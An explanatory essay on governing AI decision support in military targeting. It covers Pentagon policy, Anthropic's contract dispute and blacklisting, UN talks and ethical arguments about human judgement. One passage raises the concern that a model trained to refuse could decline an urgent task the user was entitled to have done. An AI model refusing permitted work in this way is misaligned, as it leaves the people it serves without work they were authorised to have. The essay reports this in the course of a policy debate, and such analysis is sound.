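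Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul*, written while the update was pending, argues for a smaller revision. It says people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces use the weapons. Tighter definitions would help with that confusion, but they would help less with target lists unless the department also decided which planning and targeting software the directive covers.

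### From ethical principles to "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles are broader than the directive because they cover AI in general. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its methods and data. An analyst should therefore be able to find out where a proposed target's label came from and when someone last checked it. But the principles do not define "appropriate" care and understanding, and they give outsiders no way to enforce them.

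Hegseth shifted the emphasis to speed in his memorandum of 9 January 2026, telling the department to adopt AI much faster and arguing that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. One project in the memorandum would develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, so the push for speed also covers software that recommends targets.

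It also directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, and to use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. This instruction led directly to the dispute with Anthropic. It leaves the limits on military use almost entirely to the law, which provides little guidance on how an officer should review a machine's advice.

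The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, addresses that review more directly. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The commitment covers decision support as well as weapons. However, the declaration is not legally binding, and the experiments described earlier give only limited evidence that training helps people catch a machine's errors.

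### Nuclear launch

A February 2023 draft of the same declaration would have required human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. "Informing" could have covered advice, but the final version, published that November, left the whole clause out.

The United States adopted a similar rule in October 2024, in a framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. The framework prohibited agencies from taking humans out of the loop for actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. It also required rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff when AI was used to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, which made it one of the few US rules to deal specifically with advice about attacks.

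NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which would include the framework. It ordered officials to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that the order only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The order does keep general requirements for testing, legality and accountability, but these are easier to satisfy than a ban on a specific use.

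Two narrower commitments from late 2024 concern nuclear weapons. In November, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. In December, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A language model that advised a president to threaten a nuclear strike would break neither commitment, as long as people made the decision and carried it out. The advisory experiments described earlier tested this kind of use.

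### What the Red Cross asks for

The most detailed recommendations on decision support come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promote the law of war. It commissioned a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and published its own observations alongside it. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* accepts that commanders may use computer analysis, and that this may help them meet their duty to consider all available information. But it says people must make the legal judgements themselves, including whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

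According to the ICRC, commanders are unlikely to satisfy the law if they rely on a single system's output to decide that an object is a lawful target. An officer who saw a building marked as a barracks in Maven would therefore probably need another source before approving an attack. The ICRC cannot impose this interpretation, though the law itself is binding.

Its observations also explain how a review can become a formality. Suppose one analyst used to identify a vehicle, a second checked who was nearby, a third estimated the blast and a fourth chose the weapon. If a program combines these steps and recommends a strike, the officer may be left to decide only whether to trust the program. That decision is harder than any of the four it replaced, because the officer would have to know how errors in one step affect the others.

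The ICRC recommends that users be able to understand and challenge a system's output, check it against another source and have enough time to deliberate. It notes that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. These measures fit the evidence from Gaza and the experiments better than a requirement for human approval alone. Their weakness is that the ICRC asks for "sufficient" scrutiny and time, so an armed force that gives each target 20 seconds can call that sufficient unless someone sets a minimum or tests how many errors its reviewers catch.

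### The UN talks

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts produced the draft text for these talks, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The group's chair introduced the first version in 2024, during three years of formal and informal talks that a United Nations transcript describes as "demanding and often challenging".

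Under the draft, a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if it finds, chooses and attacks its target "without intervention by a human operator". A system that waits for a person to approve each target would probably not qualify. A weapon would still qualify if a person only set general parameters in advance, such as the type of vehicle to attack. The draft does not explain how much a person must do for an approval to count as intervention.

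This leaves a gap in the draft's safeguards. The draft would have states limit how long and over what area an autonomous weapon operates, and how many attacks it can make. These limits would not apply to a program that proposed 1,000 targets in a day if a person approved each one. It would also have states reduce automation bias as far as possible, but only for autonomous weapons. Excessive trust in the machine is at least as serious a problem for an analyst working through a target list, whom the clause would not help, as for an operator deciding whether to launch or stop an autonomous weapon.

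In January 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented changes to the draft to observers, including civil society groups (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference works by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate.

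The experts instead have until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate.

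Three days later, ICRC president Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). That wording is broad enough to include targeting software, which a treaty based on the current draft would not cover.

### What Anthropic refused

Few binding rules cover military AI, so a supplier's contract can become one of the stricter limits. In July 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The company accepted most military uses but excluded mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop these exclusions, and it declined.

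Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble scattered and individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. On weapons, he said that even fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability.

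The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He added that the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* describes the Pentagon as wanting the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The public statements support a narrower claim, that the Pentagon denied planning either use but wanted to make that decision itself.

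Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to support targeting through Maven, and its exclusions did not cover targets that a person approves. Anthropic and the Pentagon therefore had no declared disagreement about decision support. Anthropic made nearly the same distinction as Directive 3000.09, between targets selected by a person and targets selected by a machine. Its terms would have done no more than the directive to make sure that a person examined the target properly.

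### The blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to agree. If the company refused, the Pentagon threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", which would restrict its use in defence work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act. That law lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

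On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude still in use. The formal notice in early March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic read it as applying only to the use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts.

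Rival companies accepted different terms. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the blacklisting. That agreement also allowed all lawful purposes, but barred the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons "independently" wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI later added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

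OpenAI's restriction on weapons therefore depends on the government's own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but lets senior officials approve a fully autonomous weapon, so the restriction may not rule one out. As further protections, OpenAI said that it would run the models only in the cloud, which makes them hard to put inside a weapon, and that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at signing. If a court accepted that reading, a later rewrite of the directive would not loosen the restriction. Neither OpenAI's terms nor xAI's prevented the Pentagon from using a model to recommend targets for a person to approve.

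### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, it challenged the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and a label applied under a defence procurement law. It challenged a second label in the federal appeals court in Washington, because that label was applied under a federal purchasing law that requires challenges to go directly to that court.

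Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her in late March and ruled against the government on 27 August. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, Lin found that the supply chain risk label was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government's negotiating position. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that she called it "unlawful retaliation". The final order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

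Anthropic lost the Washington case, which Fortune's *Judge* (2026) describes as separate and narrower. In September the appeals court upheld the second label, finding "ample support" for it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one judge dissented and that Anthropic was considering its options.

Both rulings can stand because the courts considered different measures under different laws. The defence procurement law defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which poorly describes an American company that openly negotiates its terms. The law in the Washington case refers to interference by "any person". The September ruling therefore let the government use the supply chain risk label in purchasing, while the August ruling barred the wider boycott.

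NSPM-11 had meanwhile extended the Pentagon's position to other suppliers. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that wish to limit government use.

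The text leaves some room to dispute that reading. A clause that forbids a use gives the company grounds to complain or end the contract, whereas a remote switch would let it stop the software mid-operation. The memorandum clearly prohibits the switch. Its references to contractual clauses and to preventing use could also cover such a clause, and a cautious supplier would probably assume they do.

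### Who should decide?

The case for the Pentagon begins with democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law or withhold money, and courts can punish unlawful conduct, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, a commander might have to remember which missions each supplier allowed, and a company could change its terms after the armed forces came to depend on its product. The appeals ruling strengthened this argument. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary favourable to the government, Eastman (2026) takes the ruling's central point to be that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

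An Anthropic executive told the San Francisco court in a sworn statement that the company could not shut down or alter Claude on the military's classified systems. This is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic could interfere remotely, but it does not fully address the Pentagon's concerns. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and a model can do so without anyone accessing it remotely. An officer might discover such a refusal only when the model declined an urgent task.

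Anthropic's case rests partly on the idea that a company which has tested its model may have better evidence of its failures than the buyer. An engine maker can decline to certify an engine for a use it considers unsafe, even if the customer could lawfully try it. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was similar, since it concerned reliability and could change as models improved. A more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective, so Anthropic's objection to surveillance depended instead on a judgement about liberty, where a company has no special expertise.

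How much "any lawful use" limits the military also depends on the law. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the main restriction on them is a directive that the executive branch can rewrite. Trump ordered it to do so three months into the dispute. The Pentagon can fairly reply that this is a reason for Congress to act, and that the absence of a law does not give the decision to a supplier.

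Suppose senior officials approve a drone that will attack landing ships by itself if the enemy jams its radio link. Under the Pentagon's terms, that approval would be enough to allow the use of Anthropic's model in the drone. Anthropic's terms would require the Pentagon to use another model or persuade the company to make an exception. Negotiating during an invasion could cost lives, but if the model cannot reliably tell a landing ship from a ferry, the drone could kill ferry passengers even with official approval.

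Much of the conflict disappears if the Pentagon can buy from someone else and Anthropic can decline the work. This is roughly the distinction Lin drew between ending a contract and punishing a company. Such an arrangement protects the company's freedom to refuse but does little to restrain the armed forces. Once competitors accept broader terms, one company's refusal affects which model the military uses but may not affect how it uses AI.

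### Proposals before Congress

Congress could set a limit that applies regardless of which supplier the Pentagon chooses. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

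The first phrase comes from Directive 3000.09. Putting it in a statute would stop a defence secretary from removing it by rewriting the directive. The draft's provisions concern military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might also cover some decision-support systems, depending on the final text. But the phrase's main weakness would remain, because nobody has said what level of judgement is appropriate.

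At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses questioned whether human approval was enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports their concern that targeting could outpace people's ability to check it. The Senate's wording would not resolve this by itself, because "appropriate" is open to interpretation and an officer who approved a target every minute could still be described as exercising judgement. A statute could address the problem more directly by setting requirements that inspectors could check: a second source for each planned target, a recent date on the evidence and regular tests of how many planted errors reviewers catch.

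## The arguments over where human judgement must remain

Lawmakers have to decide which decisions need a person before they can require a second source or a recent date for each target. Four arguments support keeping people in charge of decisions to kill, and a fifth is that doing so can lead to more deaths. Philosophers developed most of these arguments for autonomous weapons, so the arguments need some adjustment when software only recommends a target and an officer approves it.

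### Someone must answer for a killing

Sparrow, a philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming its programmers could be unfair, because they may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong people and could not have predicted what it later learned from experience. Blaming the commander would also be unfair, because he sent the aircraft out but did not control its choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is unethical because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the bombing.

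He thought that requiring human approval would avoid this for a while, but that a version of the problem would remain whenever the person relied on a computer's judgement. A fighter pilot, for example, might see icons that software has drawn from radar data to mark each aircraft as friend or foe. If a wrong icon leads the pilot to shoot down a friendly plane, it is unclear whether the pilot should be held responsible.

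Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller (*Just War and Robots' Killings*, 2016) use the same comparison to argue against him. Adults who arm children are responsible for what the children do, just as someone who lets a learner drive alone shares responsibility for a crash. By the same reasoning, the officers and politicians who deploy a robot are responsible for its killings.

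Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap, in which people die and nobody is to blame. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard, for example, a once-in-300-years flood could still destroy it and kill people. A weapon could likewise meet a justified standard of reliability and still kill a civilian. Governments would be responsible for setting that standard, engineers for meeting it and commanders for staying within the weapon's limits.

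With decision support, an officer has approved the attack, so it is easier to hold someone responsible than with an autonomous weapon. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility and can do so for autonomous weapons too.

Criminal law is harder to apply to AI. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of war crimes that they knowingly failed to prevent or punish. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to adapt the doctrine by treating software as a "digital subordinate", so that developers, procurement officers and operators could count as commanders too. The paper also proposes accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely.

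Both proposals would work better against recklessness than against honest mistakes. Software cannot intend a crime, and an officer who reasonably mistakes a school for a barracks may not have committed one. A court might then find no crime for which a superior could be liable. It is also odd to call developers "commanders", because they have no power to discipline the officers who use their product.

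A senior person could instead accept responsibility in advance, which Champagne and Tonkens call "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. Whether this is enough depends on what responsibility is for. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes three gaps: nobody deserves the blame, nobody can explain the decision, or nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Accepting responsibility in advance deals only with blame. Records of the software's output may help to explain a decision, although *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against mistaking traceability for accountability. To prevent harm, someone must have evidence, time and the power to refuse.

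Software can limit a person's choices without removing the person from the decision. *Don't blame me* (2026) examines a system that greys out any action it classes as unsafe, sometimes leaving only one to select. This may make the decision safer, but it also weakens the reason for having a responsible person there.

### Respect for the person killed

Some critics would object to machine targeting even if someone could be held responsible for every death. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) identifies two claims in their argument. The status claim is that nobody should reduce a person to an object of calculation. The agency claim is that decisions affecting basic rights must come from deliberation by accountable people. The critics conclude that if a machine's calculation determines who dies, the killing violates the victim's dignity, even when the victim is a lawful target.

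In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) applied a similar argument to enemy soldiers because he thought autonomous weapons failed to show them respect. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the contrast with accepted weapons illusory. For example, an artillery shell fired at a map reference seems to show no more respect to the soldiers it kills.

The philosopher Leonard Kahn proposes a test for autonomous weapons instead of a ban. His essay in the collection *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (2023) sets a basic standard of respect that attacks in a just war must meet. An attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from non-combatants, not target non-combatants, and minimise incidental harm to them. The standard concerns how the attack treats people, so a machine could in principle meet it.

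The strongest reply to the dignity argument is that the duty to protect people from wrongful death comes before the duty to have a human decide whether they die. Suppose officers working alone would mistakenly kill six civilians in a campaign, and officers using software would kill four. Refusing the software on grounds of dignity would lead to two more deaths, which is hard to reconcile with respect for the people killed.

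This reply is convincing if the figures are reliable and the software does not lead to more attacks. It also shows that part of the status claim is about evidence. An army might kill a man because his phone records statistically resembled a militant's, but a human analyst could have relied on the same records. The agency claim applies more directly to decision support, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has hardly deliberated.

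### What nobody can list in advance

Proportionality judgements have no common scale for military advantage and civilian lives, and the relevant facts change from one attack to the next, so programmers cannot list them all beforehand. Wood and Rebera conclude that commanders need practical judgement, an ability to see what matters in a situation without simply applying a rule. One of their examples is the "naked soldier", a lawful target whom an enemy might choose not to shoot because he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine.

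In *War and Technology*, French describes a case from the US operation in Somalia. Colonel Michael Campbell, a US Marine, had orders to destroy three tanks on the edge of a poor community. When their turrets turned towards his troops, his subordinates urgently asked to fire first, but something made him hesitate. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing inside. French asks how much more pressure Campbell would have felt to fire if software had firmly identified the tanks as urgent targets.

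But people also weigh these things badly. If enemy crews had been in the tanks, Campbell's hesitation could have killed his own troops. Software might have helped him, for instance by pointing out that the engines were cold.

Wood and Rebera argue that if people could write this kind of sensitivity down as rules, programmers would probably have put it into software already. But current AI models learn largely from examples, so they might be able to learn the skill even if no one can write down rules for it.

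French gives a better reason for caution, citing an experiment in which researchers trained a program on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. Every wolf stood in snow, and the program learned to label an animal a wolf if the background was snowy or light. Too many of the graduate students who reviewed its answers trusted it, although they had studied machine learning. The researchers had made the program bad on purpose, and current vision models are far better, but a model can still give correct answers in testing by relying on a cue that fails in other settings.

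Human error is a good reason to give commanders better information. It does not show that a formula would weigh lives better than commands do, because, as with triage, there is no agreed right answer to judge either by. The argument from context therefore supports leaving the weighing to people, but it is not a reason to keep software from handling the facts they weigh.

### Losing the habit of judgement

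If commanders need practical judgement, they also need to practise it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling, in which people lose moral skills they no longer exercise, and critics see the same danger in delegating triage to AI.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that decision support can weaken military officers' judgement even while it improves their decisions. They start from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by deliberating about particular cases, much as they become brave by doing brave things. By the same reasoning, officers who keep accepting a program's recommendations form a habit of accepting them.

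Ringquist and Thompson want the Army to keep the software, and they suggest that ignoring a useful tool may be imprudent. Their rule for command is that "the commander must decide". They recommend teaching staff processes both with and without AI, since units may lose access to it in war.

The argument about deskilling is plausible, but it comes without measurements. The danger may be greatest for beginners. French cites a study in which senior medical professionals mostly trusted their own judgement, while less experienced doctors tended to defer to an AI system. An officer who has always worked with the software may never develop the skill. In *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, Sigurd Hovd considers institutions the most likely source of ethical deskilling. A headquarters may better preserve its officers' judgement if it rewards them for questioning recommendations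 rather than for clearing the list.

Wood and Rebera reply that judgement is also a resource that runs out. A commander facing attacks on several fronts could let software intercept incoming missiles to save her attention for harder choices. They propose that commanders delegate to opaque systems only when they would otherwise exhaust their judgement. A commander who has delegated should therefore end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, since having much left would mean she delegated unnecessarily.

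That rule would keep commanders in practice, but it would leave them little in reserve for a surprise late in the day. Exhausted people may also misjudge how exhausted they are. Wood and Rebera admit that they have no sure way to protect a skill if software always takes over the same task. The time software frees can sharpen commanders' judgement, but only if they spend it on difficult decisions rather than more targets. An army could test this by randomly assigning staffs to work with or without the software for six months, then comparing them in an exercise without it.

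### If machines make fewer mistakes

Simpson and Müller cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin as a defender of judging weapons by their results. On this view, using robots is justified if they would cause fewer deaths than human soldiers. By the same reasoning, if staffs make fewer wrongful strikes when they use targeting software, withholding it leads to more deaths.

Simpson and Müller also defend some use of robots, but they think a lower death toll is not enough to justify using them. They develop an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death and a government can choose between policies.

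| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Move risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half the population | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Simpson and Müller reject moving the risk onto a minority, which saves nine more lives than halving it for everyone but makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. They would accept removing the risk for half the population, because everyone becomes safer, provided no fairer policy offers the same benefit. Robots could meet this standard by sparing one side's soldiers while reducing the danger to the other side's civilians. The remaining risk to those civilians would have to be as low as technology allows.

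This test is stricter than comparing error rates. Suppose a staff without software makes 100 strikes and gets 8 per cent of them wrong, so eight are wrongful. With software it gets 4 per cent wrong but makes 300 strikes, so 12 are wrongful. The error rate has halved, yet civilians in the area are in more danger. Defenders could reply that the extra strikes might end the war sooner, but they would need evidence for that as well.

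French adds that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A triage system that made fewer errors than medics but regularly underestimated one race's chances of survival would be unethical to use. Similarly, if most of a targeting system's errors were mistaking farm trucks for rocket launchers, the danger would be concentrated on farmers.

Arkin's conclusion follows only if the machines do commit fewer wrongful killings. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* finds that claims of fewer errors and less civilian harm "sit uneasily" with evidence from recent wars. The public record on Maven and Lavender lacks the counts of wrongful strikes that could settle the matter. An armed force that relies on the outcomes argument should at least collect them.

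### Why "AI" is too broad a word

A rule also has to specify what it limits, and Wood and colleagues argue that "AI" is too broad a term for this. It covers tools that fail in different ways. Clearview AI's facial recognition may match a face to the wrong person. Primer's software, which translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech, may treat a harmless local expression as suspicious. Testing the facial recognition for racial bias would not show whether the translation software handles dialect correctly.

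Maintenance software may also have the least data on the most serious failures, because a crash can destroy the aircraft's records. Even office tools can be dangerous. If a language model summarised the rules of engagement and replaced "hostile act" with "hostile intent", troops might fire without authority. Wood and colleagues think the Pentagon's GAMECHANGER tool avoids most of this risk because it mainly finds policy documents for staff to read.

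Wood and colleagues want lawmakers and researchers to name the type of system and its task. Under that approach, software that recommends targets would raise more concern than software that processes intelligence, because it lets people offload the decision about who might die. But they acknowledge that both kinds can make the same mistake, and that the context of use usually matters more than the system itself. Users can also choose a name that avoids scrutiny. The Israeli military calls Lavender a database, and if officials accepted that description, it could easily evade a rule about "target recommendation systems".

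### A depot beside a clinic

The main proposals use different criteria to determine where human judgement must remain: the software's function, whether anyone can reverse the decision, the time available for review, the level of command, or whether the decision is about using nuclear weapons. A hypothetical case shows how much the proposals differ.

At 14:00 software recommends a strike on a depot that probably holds 200 rockets and stands 80 metres from a clinic. The software estimates that a strike now would kill 15 civilians, and that one after the clinic closes at 18:00 would kill two. The brigade commander can approve strikes estimated to kill fewer than ten civilians, and division headquarters decides on the rest. The staff wait. At 20:00 trucks arrive to remove the rockets, and the only aircraft in range can stay for another 90 seconds.

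| Where the line runs | At 14:00, with hours to decide | At 20:00, with 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Function: logistics yes, targeting no | Staff may not use the recommendation | Staff may not use the recommendation |
| Reversibility | Software may send a drone to look; a person decides on the strike | The same |
| Time for review | Staff may use the recommendation, because they can check it | Staff may not use it |
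| Level of command | Division decides | Brigade decides |
| Nuclear use | No limit | No limit |

The time rule becomes stricter as the evening goes on, and at 20:00 nobody may act on the recommendation. The command rule becomes looser over the same period, allowing a more junior officer to approve it alone.

Banning software from targeting is a simple way to limit it by function, but the ban would not cover logistics software, which may also shape an attack. Suppose logistics software sends a brigade's small guided bombs to another unit, so an aircraft carries a large bomb whose blast will reach a clinic near the target. The ban could also stop software from warning officers that the clinic is there. A better version would let software flag problems with targets but not propose them. A person would still have to review the warnings, since an enemy could register its depots as clinics.

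People cannot undo a strike the way they could correct a bad shipping schedule in DART. At the depot, however, the harm from holding fire may also be irreversible, because the rockets could hit a town the next morning. The rule leaves the strike decision to a person but does not help them choose between the two dangers.

CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that people deliberate less when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's model at 02:47 and has 90 seconds to approve it, including 30 for the legal officer. The commander improvises a procedure and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about the decision for six months because no published Australian standard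 explained how to make it.

A strict time rule would forbid relying on software in such cases. It would need an exception for defence against incoming missiles, where a crew may not survive without automation, though the Patriot accidents show that this exception carries its own risks. In the depot example, the staff could do most of the judging in the afternoon. The commander might approve a strike on condition that the trucks arrive after 18:00 and a drone confirms that the clinic is empty, and would then use the last 90 seconds to check those two facts.

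Some decisions could be reserved for humans at a particular level of command. This would fit the way armed forces already work, since according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) they assign responsibility through command more than through direct control. The Cove's article suggests requiring a second authority when expected civilian harm passes a threshold. But a local commander may know the software's faults better than a general does, and the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* argues that commanders must become familiar with how such systems work to meet their legal duty of good faith.

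The depot example shows another flaw in a threshold based on estimated deaths. If the clinic has a maternity ward open all night and the register omits it, the estimate of two deaths is far too low, and the error also keeps the decision at brigade level, where it gets less scrutiny. A threshold based on distance from a protected building would avoid this, because the clinic is 80 metres from the depot whatever its opening hours.

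Requiring human judgement for nuclear use is the clearest line and the easiest for rival states to accept, but it does not limit the strike, which would be conventional even if the rockets could carry nuclear warheads. An enemy might still see the strike as an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces, and escalate.

Carrico's division between autonomy at rest and autonomy in motion would not settle the case either. The software falls under autonomy at rest, but he wanted a human in the loop for both kinds, and an officer who pressed "approve" at 20:00 would meet that condition.

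The five arguments support different limits on automation. Concern about responsibility supports requiring a named commander, and concern about context supports allowing time for review. The dignity argument supports barring software from choosing people to kill, but applies less strongly when the target is a depot. Deskilling is a reason to make staffs work regularly without the software, whatever the limits are. Those who judge by outcomes would accept any of these limits, or none, depending on how many wrongful deaths each one prevented.

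Combining the lines may therefore work better than choosing one. The Cove's article proposes that the Australian military set a standard for each of the 45 combinations of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI, but it doesn't supply any of the standards. The depot would move from one combination to another between 14:00 and 20:00 while the software stayed the same, so the standards would also have to specify when an earlier approval expires.
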